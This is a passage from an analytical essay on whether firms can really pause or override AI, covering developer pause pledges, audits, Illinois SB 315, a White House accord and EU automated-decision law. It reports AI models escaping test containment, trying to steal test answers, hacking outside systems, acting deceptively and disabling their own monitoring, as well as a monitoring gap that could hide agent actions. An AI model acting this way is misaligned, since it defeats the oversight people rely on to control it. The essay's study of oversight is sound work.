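Kulveit and colleagues predict that strict oversight will put firms at a disadvantage, but they don't measure how large the disadvantage would be. Oversight could also attract customers, particularly after a competitor's AI has caused a scandal.

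### Promises to pause

Developers of the most capable AI systems compete intensely, so their conduct is a useful test of whether competition keeps organisations from stopping when it is costly. Some had promised to stop under certain conditions.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which makes the competitive argument against stopping alone part of its policy.

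Withdrawing a promise to pause can be more honest than leaving it in place when nobody intends to honour it. But employees and outsiders then have a harder time demanding a pause, because they can no longer cite the company's own rule.

The *Preparedness Framework* of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, formally requires safeguards when a model under development reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous capability. The safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. The company itself decides whether a model has reached that level and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

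In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They were being tested on their hacking skills and, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), were trying to steal the answers. Safety experts told Fortune that the models might have reached a level at which OpenAI's own rules required it to pause their development. OpenAI evidently disagreed, since the first model it designated as Critical was a different one, Astra, in September.

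### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

OpenAI first stopped the activity that had allowed the break-in. On 20 July, it shut down the container service used for training, a service that runs code in separate software environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says the company also paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

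OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. This pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller-scale training and tests.

OpenAI's second reason to slow down was that it couldn't rule out that Astra's hacking abilities were Critical. On 7 August, the company announced that it would delay the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

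OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). By 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments, but considered Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model later that month, with tighter limits on access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI has given slightly different explanations for the summer measures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But OpenAI's August post gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency. In September, OpenAI said that by pausing reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face incident, it had acted on its commitment to slow or stop unsafe development. The break-in therefore seems to have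 prompted the pause, even if OpenAI had already planned some of the safeguards.

The cost is harder to establish because OpenAI's August post mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Outside experts told Fortune that the company had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in. That estimate excludes the cost of the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. This expense continues as long as the monitoring does, whereas the cost of a two-week pause ends fairly soon.

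OpenAI's new monitoring comes with a rule that makes stopping easier. When it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff therefore have to justify continuing, whereas the Home Office asks its caseworkers for a reason only when they reject its own system's recommendation.

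### The September pause and its aftermath

On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it manually.

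If the 30-minute rule applied to this run, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. The automatic shutdown failed for technical reasons, not because of its cost. But the person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed the shutdown had worked, so an automatic stop can also make people slower to use a manual one.

OpenAI responded with a broader pause than in the summer. It suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and abandoned the affected run to start a new one. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to the escape on 20 September.

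The dates support OpenAI's explanation. The company resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. So the pause began on the day of the escape, five days before OpenAI disclosed the government incidents. Public attention may have influenced when OpenAI announced the pause, but probably didn't cause it.

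OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded in several ways. The company then fixed the weaknesses they exploited, tightened its restrictions on internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

Outsiders can't yet confirm that these repairs were sufficient. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that during a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier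 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In September, OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it had been more deceptive than earlier models in internal tests (Engadget, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*). The cancellation may last much longer than the pauses in training, since resuming the training of other models doesn't make Astra fit for release.

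Anthropic stopped some work too, although it had dropped its pledge. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its agents had earlier escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. A company can therefore pause some work without a binding promise, but it then chooses the conditions itself.

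### Do these pauses refute the claim?

The pauses do refute the strongest version of the claim, that competition prevents developers from stopping at all. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in three months and gave up a planned product launch, with no guarantee that its competitors would do the same. According to KQED, it expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

They fit a weaker version much better, in which developers stop briefly, stop only part of their work, and usually do so after an incident that is likely to become public. Hugging Face knew about the July break-in, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it entirely secret. The two insurers likewise have more reason to stop once customers know about the fault.

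Two of the decisions fit less well. OpenAI slowed Astra because of its own assessment of the model's abilities, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Neither model had caused a known incident at the time. However, both decisions came within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, while politicians and experts were pressing OpenAI to slow down. They therefore don't show whether a developer would give up a product over worrying test results without a recent incident or outside pressure.

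A partial stop can be adequate. OpenAI could hold back the most dangerous training while continuing small experiments that help it test its safeguards, just as the insurer could withdraw its model from one type of claim. But a partial stop is inadequate if the work that continues is just as dangerous. Outsiders can't easily judge whether that was true of OpenAI's summer measures, because the company hasn't published a full list of what continued or a total for what it stopped.

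The pauses are also weak evidence about organisations that use AI in their daily work. Nobody is waiting for a decision from a model that is still in training. OpenAI kept its researchers, and customers could still use the models it had already released, so a pause caused delay and left equipment idle but didn't create a backlog. The insurer, by contrast, would have to give up a service other people already depend on. A closer comparison would be a developer that withdraws a model its customers use every day and has nothing to replace it with.

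Competition remained a concern during the pauses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke in August of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside the company. A developer that expects others to build equally dangerous systems has a reason to stop only briefly, because a long pause would delay its own work without preventing theirs.

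A joint pause would avoid this problem, but agreements between competitors can break competition law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. This helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

### The right to stop work on the Deepwater Horizon

The oil industry gave its workers a formal right to stop dangerous work long before AI developers wrote their policies. On the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP leased from Transocean, crew members could halt an operation they considered unsafe. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 workers.

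The 2011 investigation by the US offshore drilling regulator concluded that the crew had contributed to the blowout by failing to stop work after several hazards and warnings. The crew included employees of BP, Transocean and other contractors. Many people at different companies therefore had the right to stop work, but none of them used it in time.

Stopping would have been expensive. President Obama's National Commission on the disaster reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that the project was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. It also described a survey of the rig's crew from the month before the blowout, in which 46% said some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey suggests that many of the crew doubted whether they could safely speak up, though it doesn't show that fear silenced anybody on the day of the blowout.

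The cost of stopping doesn't fully explain what happened, because the crew believed the well was safe and would have had no reason to stop work even if stopping cost nothing. Hours before the explosion, they tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back oil and gas. Pressure kept building in the drill pipe, which meant that the cement wasn't holding. The crew discussed the readings, accepted a mistaken explanation for them and decided that the well had passed.

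The Commission's chief counsel said he had found no case of anyone knowingly putting money ahead of safety. But the Commission found that many of the decisions that increased the risk had saved the companies time and money. Pressure to finish may have made people more inclined to accept a reassuring explanation of the test. If so, the cost of stopping affected their judgement as well as their willingness to act. The investigators couldn't measure this effect separately.

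After the disaster, the US government suspended new deepwater drilling in the Gulf from late May to October 2010. The suspension was expensive, but it applied to every company there, so stopping gave no local competitor an advantage.

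## Why can audits and executive statements confirm an override nobody can use?

An audit of the Deepwater Horizon's written procedures could have confirmed that crew members had the right to stop dangerous work, but it would not have revealed that many of them thought colleagues were afraid to speak up. An audit of AI oversight can likewise confirm that people have the right to override a system without showing whether they feel able to do so.

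### What an auditor checks

Suppose the invented insurer hires an auditor to find out whether people can override its claims model. She collects documents, tries the controls and reads the log.

| What the auditor finds | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that lets reviewers reject any proposal | Reviewers have formal authority | Whether anyone penalises them for using it |
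| The names of 20 reviewers | Somebody is responsible for each claim | Whether 57.6 seconds per claim is enough |
| A reject button and an off switch that both work | Overriding is technically possible | Who would decide claims with the model off |
| Training certificates | Reviewers attended a course | Whether they can spot errors in a real queue |
| A log with 50 rejections a day | Reviewers sometimes override | How many errors they let through |

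An auditor can report that human override is in place even though reviewers have no time to use it and managers can't accept the consequences of using it. This is possible because her checks didn't cover time, penalties, manual fallback or behaviour under pressure.

Some of these are easy to add. She can divide the reviewers' working hours by the number of claims, and she can see from staff records that nobody replaced the 210 assessors. Penalties are harder to find, because they may be part of a bonus scheme that another department runs, or may be a supervisor's remarks. She would have to watch reviewers on a busy day to learn how they behave under pressure.

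The insurer also pays for the audit and agrees its scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers might mistake for a broader endorsement. Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she stands to gain if companies come to expect more thorough ones.

Published rules on oversight don't help the auditor much. Mitchell and colleagues note that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do, such as interpret outputs and intervene, but barely address whether overseers can realistically do these things at each decision.

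### Design tests and operating tests

Financial auditors test a control in two ways. A design test checks whether the control would prevent or detect errors if competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as written. An operating test checks whether people actually carried it out that way. The US standard for auditing companies' financial controls, AS 2201, requires both. Its operating test includes whether the person performing the control has the authority and competence to do so effectively.

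At the insurer, a design test of the off switch would check who may use it and whether using it stops the model. An operating test would examine the times managers used it. If they never did, the auditor has nothing to examine. She can try the switch herself, but that only shows her that it works.

Reviewers' rejections leave more evidence, but it is selective. Suppose the auditor picks 25 rejections from the log and finds a written reason and a corrected decision for each. The control seems to have worked every time, but the sample contains only overrides that somebody completed. If a reviewer noticed a wrong denial and let it through to meet a quota, the log lists an acceptance. To find such cases, the auditor has to sample acceptances too.

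A reviewer needs more than authority and competence, and AS 2201 doesn't require auditors to consider the burden a control places on the person performing it. This matters less for a task such as a bank reconciliation, because the employee has to do it every month and a missing one is easy to notice. But a reviewer chooses whether to override, and if she doesn't, she appears to have agreed.

### Rules adopted for outsiders

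Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal rules and what it does in practice. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many policies and procedures because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them, whether or not the policies help with the work. When a policy would get in the way, the organisation keeps it but lets the work carry on separately from it. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely, and people assume that their colleagues act in good faith.

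This theory predicts that insurers with very different workloads will have similar override policies, and that few will measure how many errors their reviewers catch. An insurer that measured this regularly and hired more reviewers when the figure fell would be evidence against the theory.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's own systems of control instead of the work itself. Organisations respond by producing things that auditors can check. The audit becomes a ritual that reassures outsiders but may reveal little about the quality of the work. If Power is right, audits will lead to more records of overrides without making overrides easier to use. Audits could even make overriding harder, if auditors want to see a written reason each time.

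From 1992 onwards, Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described how US employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but were vague about what employers had to do. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which signalled compliance but didn't necessarily change whom they hired or promoted. Judges later came to treat the existence of such structures as evidence of compliance. If Edelman's account of symbolic compliance applies to AI, organisations will respond to vague demands for "effective" oversight with a policy and a named reviewer, and regulators will gradually accept these as sufficient.

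All three theories explain how an unusable override can last for years without anyone lying about it. But formal commitments sometimes change practice later. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett described a US primary school where accountability policies had little influence on teaching until a new principal began to enforce them, which caused turmoil among the teachers. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly compared diversity measures at 708 US workplaces over three decades. Workplaces that made particular people or committees responsible for diversity saw the broadest increases in the share of women and Black people in management, while diversity training had much less effect.

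A policy that nobody can use today may therefore be an early step towards a usable one. An auditor can check whether the insurer has added reviewers or lowered quotas since adopting the policy. If reviewers still have 57.6 seconds per claim three years later, decoupling is the more likely explanation.

### What an override rate conceals

The insurer's log is the auditor's most direct evidence of what reviewers do. It lists 50 rejections a day, an override rate of 0.5%, which is consistent with very different situations:

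| Situation | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals rejected | Correct proposals rejected | Wrong decisions issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, careful reviewers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaccurate model, reviewers catch a tenth of errors | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 |
| Inaccurate model, reviewers reject at random | 500 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | about 545 |

Reviewers might reject AI outputs at random if a manager wanted more overrides before the next audit. A target for the override rate could therefore lead to worse decisions even though the log would look better.

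*Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an article in the human resources publication People Managing People, suggests that an executive pick three processes in which AI influences important decisions, count the documented overrides over six months and read what happened after each one. It argues that a count of zero most likely means either that the system gave nobody reason to disagree or that the right to disagree exists only on paper. The heart-sound experiment suggests another explanation, since its participants were free to disagree but often didn't recognise the AI's errors.

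Looking at what happened after each override is probably more useful than counting overrides. If a recruiter overruled a screening tool and then had to defend herself to her manager, the executive learns something about the consequences of overriding. But many organisations don't keep the necessary records. Kaan Esendemir, an enterprise architect, told People Managing People that they usually record the final outcome but not always the disagreement. The insurer might have a record that it paid a claim, but not that its model had proposed denying it.

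Contributors to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on the European Commission's Futurium forum, want organisations to be able to show what a clinician saw when she overrode an AI, which version of the model she was using and whether she could still change the outcome. One contributor notes that nobody can establish this last point afterwards unless the system recorded it at the time. These are opinions, not research, and the person who started the discussion promotes her own record-keeping framework.

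Keeping better records can also make overriding more work. One proposal on the forum is to record what the decision was about, what the clinician was trying to protect, the limits of her authority and her reasons. If she has to write all this down only when she disagrees with the AI, she has a new reason to agree. Software could automatically record the model version and the information on her screen, both when she overrides the AI and when she accepts its output.

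### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test measures how often reviewers catch errors, which can't be determined from the log. The auditor places claims with known errors in the reviewers' queue and counts how many they reject. If they reject 20 out of 200, their catch rate is about 10%, or roughly 7% to 15% after allowing for chance.

The auditor can also use the result to estimate how many errors the model makes. If all 50 daily rejections are correct, and reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones, the model makes about 500 errors a day. The 7% to 15% range for the catch rate implies about 330 to 710. She also needs to check whether the rejections are correct, because if only 30 of the 50 were, her estimate would fall to 300.

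Alternatively, she could ask experienced assessors to decide 200 randomly chosen accepted claims again, without seeing the model's proposals. At ten minutes per claim, this takes about 33 hours. She should expect to find about nine wrong decisions with the inaccurate model and reviewers who catch a tenth of its errors, and none with the accurate model and careful reviewers. This method uses real errors, but it requires assessors the insurer may no longer have. It is also inefficient when errors are rare. If one accepted claim in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 200 will probably contain no errors, whereas planting errors always gives her enough cases.

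However, planted errors can be unrealistic. If they are too obvious, reviewers will seem better at catching errors than they are. The auditor could copy mistakes found through appeals, but these exclude the mistakes nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

Reviewers who know they are being tested may also look more carefully. Even if they don't know, planting errors makes errors more common and therefore easier to find. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), people searching for objects in images missed about 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. If the auditor plants all 200 errors on one day, they make up 2% of the queue. Spread over 20 working days, they make up 0.1%, which disturbs the reviewers' normal work much less. Someone also has to intercept the planted errors that reviewers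 miss, or claimants will receive wrong denials.

An auditor can't tell from a low catch rate why reviewers accepted the errors. They may have failed to notice them, or noticed them and decided that rejecting them wasn't worth the trouble. To investigate, the auditor can repeat the test with the quota suspended and no explanations required. Suppose the reviewers then catch 120 of 200 errors instead of 20. Time and paperwork would account for 100 of the 180 errors they had let through. The 80 they still accept would suggest that they also lack skill or information.

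Even a perfect score would cover only individual claims. To learn whether managers could switch off the model, the insurer would have to practise working without it.

### What executives know

Executives seem confident that their organisations can override AI. In PwC's *Human oversight* (2026), a survey that CIO.com conducted for the consultancy, 92% of IT leaders were highly confident that they could override AI outputs, but only 23% were completely confident that their workforce understood AI's limitations. Although 93% of decision-makers considered oversight important or critical, only 7% had embedded it consistently across the organisation.

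The difference between 92% and 23% is partly due to wording, because it is easier to have high confidence than complete confidence. PwC gives no sample size, and it has a commercial interest in showing that companies need help with AI governance. PwC also didn't ask reviewers what happens when they override the AI. The survey supports the claim that executives believe in their overrides, but it can't establish how many of those executives are mistaken.

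An executive can sincerely believe that an override works when her staff can't use it. She may have watched a demonstration in which it worked. If she phones about one customer's claim, somebody will probably correct it the same day, so overriding takes her almost no effort. Her monthly report lists completed overrides, but not the ones that reviewers decided against. She may also never have had to switch off the model and find people to do its work.

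Split responsibility can add to the problem. PwC reports that in 63% of organisations, the technology function is accountable for AI-supported decisions, although other departments often make those decisions and deal with the consequences. A technology director may know that the off switch works but not how many people can still assess a claim by hand.

Several parties gain from saying that a person can override the system. The insurer reassures its customers and regulators. The developer can sell its model as a mere aid and leave responsibility for decisions with the insurer. The Home Office and UnitedHealth also emphasised the role of human decision-makers when critics challenged IPIC and nH Predict. The reviewers gain less, since they may be blamed for errors they had no time to find.

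Outsiders should ask for more than an executive's statement when the executive has something to gain from it, even though the statement may be true. An executive who can describe the last override, including what the organization lost and what happened to the person responsible, offers much better evidence than one who points to a policy.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance and assess their internal controls. This requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

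The Act deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death of more than 50 people in one incident. It doesn't cover the insurer's reviewers or an ordinary company that uses AI to decide claims. But an audit could reveal whether a developer can stop its own models.

A pre-enactment version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer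 must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

These rules address several of Desai's concerns about independence but are less clear about what the auditor should test. DLA Piper (2026) describes a compliance audit, and much of what a developer must comply with is a safety framework it writes itself. The earlier version of the bill requires the framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer responds to serious incidents and manages risks from its internal use of models. None expressly requires that anyone be able to stop a model without unacceptable losses.

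An auditor can check whether a developer kept a promise to pause training under certain conditions, but has nothing to compare the developer's conduct with if it made no such promise. The Act could therefore encourage developers to promise less. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause before the Act passed. The Act may discourage some such changes, because a developer must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework.

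Auditors can interpret the word "empowerment" differently. One might be satisfied with an organisation chart that names the person who can halt a training run. Another might ask that person when she last did so, how long approval took and how her managers reacted. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the Act as part of a shift from documenting processes to demonstrating that they work as intended, which would require something like the second auditor's approach. The earlier version of the bill requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't specify which tests to run.

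The automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed in September during a real escape. An auditor who had looked only at the design would have found monitoring, an alert and an automatic shutdown, but an operating test could have exposed the weakness beforehand.

The bill's penalties are small compared with the cost of stopping. They reach at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Outside experts estimate that OpenAI spent more than $3 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The penalties alone would give a developer little reason to keep an expensive promise to stop, though it might also fear the publicity.

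The bill also bans materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who wrongly believes that her staff can stop a model may therefore be protected when she says so. An audit report that raised doubts about their ability to stop it would make it harder for her to claim later that her belief was reasonable.

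The bill also protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation, and gives them an anonymous internal channel for reports. It doesn't expressly protect an engineer who halts a training run and then loses a promotion. But the engineer could report what happened, and an auditor who read that report would learn something that isn't in any policy document.

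The law's future is somewhat uncertain. In November 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker called for federal AI rules that build on state laws rather than override them, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on controlling advanced AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models through internal controls, empower an internal team to ensure the controls work, have an independent outsider assess them, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results.

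The accord is clearer than the Illinois bill in requiring the outside auditor to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", which describes a test of how they work in practice. But each company decides what its controls are intended to do. Suppose a developer lets staff stop a training run only after three executives approve. An auditor could confirm that this control operates as intended, even if no engineer would risk asking for approval or could get an answer in time.

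The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it also sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test and doesn't name any auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord prescribes no single testing method and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Desai points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

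Desai sees progress in a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and a company called AIUC, which combines a conventional audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Repeated tests are more likely to reveal controls that have stopped working. But testing an agent doesn't show whether the people in charge could bear the consequences of shutting it down.

The board committee might help by asking what the organization would lose in a two-week pause, accepting that loss in advance and protecting staff who order a pause. Whether directors do this will depend partly on what they are told, and an auditor who examines only software will have nothing to report about how an override affects careers or deadlines.

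The day after the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the accord should give people more confidence that AI will work as intended. His confidence may prove justified, but he was relying on the companies' commitments, because nobody had yet had time to carry out an audit under the accord.

The accord also mentions that its steps could become law. They would then be enforceable, and formal promises that companies can now break with little consequence could start to change what companies do. But if lawmakers adopted standards the companies had written for themselves, the process would resemble the one Edelman described among employers.

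President Trump has called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates for the accord, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the companies have agreed what the controls must achieve.

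## What does the law require of an override?

The White House accord is voluntary, but several binding laws already require a person to take part in automated decisions. Some require little more than her presence. Most also call for her to have the authority to change the decision. Very few address the burden of using that authority, and the clearest statements on this are in guidance rather than legislation.

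### EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan or a social benefit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: automation is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive information.

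An organisation can also avoid the restriction by having somebody take part in each decision, so it matters how much that person has to do. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities rejected token reviews and required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK regulator, the ICO, which applied the same law at the time, added in 2019 that reviewers should not "routinely" follow a recommendation and must weigh it up.

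The insurer's reviewers have the authority to reject any proposal, and they may well be competent. But with 57.6 seconds per claim, they probably approve many proposals without reading the file. Under the guidelines, those decisions would count as solely automated. The insurer would then need one of Article 22's exceptions and, because it uses health data, either each claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. Giving reviewers too little time to use their override can therefore make the whole process unlawful, even though Article 22 has no rule on workload.

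The UK regulator's 2019 guidance came closer to addressing the burdens that discourage overrides. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the regulator wanted reviewers to be "confident that they will not be penalised" for overriding. NaviHealth's 1% target would have been hard to reconcile with this if employees risked dismissal for missing it. The regulator also wanted organisations to flag cases in which reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its outputs. Accepting an output would then involve some paperwork too, whereas the Home Office's caseworkers don't have to explain their acceptances.

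If one of the exceptions applies, the organisation doesn't have to provide a reviewer until the claimant asks for one, and that reviewer may have the same quota as every other employee. The claimant also has a right to information about how the system works. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. This right could help her find a mistake in the decision, but it doesn't clearly entitle her to know how many claims the reviewer handled that day.

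### When a person's involvement is only symbolic

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman credit because of her score, she asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, both companies could deny making an automated decision, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the lender could say its decision was not automated.

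Under the ruling, a court has to consider how much a lender relies on a score in practice, as well as whether the lender has a formal right to ignore it. But the ruling doesn't specify how much reliance is too much. A low override rate can mean that the lender's staff defer to the scores or that the scores are sound, so a court would need evidence about how the staff work.

The EDPS suggests a stricter approach in its 2025 paper on human oversight. When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer would presume that the system is making the decisions and set up oversight accordingly. One example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on whether a suspect went into custody or a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS offers the paper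 as practical advice and says it does not interpret the law, so ignoring this presumption does not in itself break the law.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human involvement in more detail in April 2023, when it ruled on cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that employees in a specialised team had made the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown that these employees' involvement was more than symbolic. It ordered Ola to explain automated decisions that affected drivers, including its use of fraud scores.

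Uber therefore couldn't defeat the claim just by pointing to employees with the power to decide. That helps people affected by a decision, who can rarely see a company's workloads or internal instructions. But the court judged particular decisions after drivers had already lost their income because of them, and it didn't set general limits on how many cases an employee may review.

The largest penalty under Article 22 was for a clearer violation. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings from passengers, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber hadn't given drivers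 enough information about these decisions.

The authority stressed that human review must be effective and able to change the outcome, according to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*. But it found that no person had reviewed the decisions, so the case offers little guidance on reviewers who have the power to change an outcome but no time to do so.

Uber has appealed, so the fine isn't final. The company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report. In Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber says that it ended automatic fraud suspensions in 2021 and deactivations based on ratings in 2022, and that people now review suspensions and drivers can dispute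 them.

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed the complaint on the drivers' behalf in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French data protection authority. A fine six years later may deter other companies, but it came too late to keep those drivers in work.

The European Commission has tried to relax Article 22 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would stop treating automated decisions as prohibited with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise among the member states then dropped the change. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI part of the package on 7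 May, but that the data protection part had taken a different course by June. In mid-October 2026, Article 22 still applied in its original form.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly than the GDPR. It regulates "high-risk" systems, including many that sort job applicants, assess eligibility for public benefits or, like Spain's VioGén, help the police assess who may become a victim of crime. For life and health insurance, the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing but not claims, so the hypothetical insurer's model may fall outside these rules, even though wrongly denying a claim can do serious harm.

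Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and detect faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
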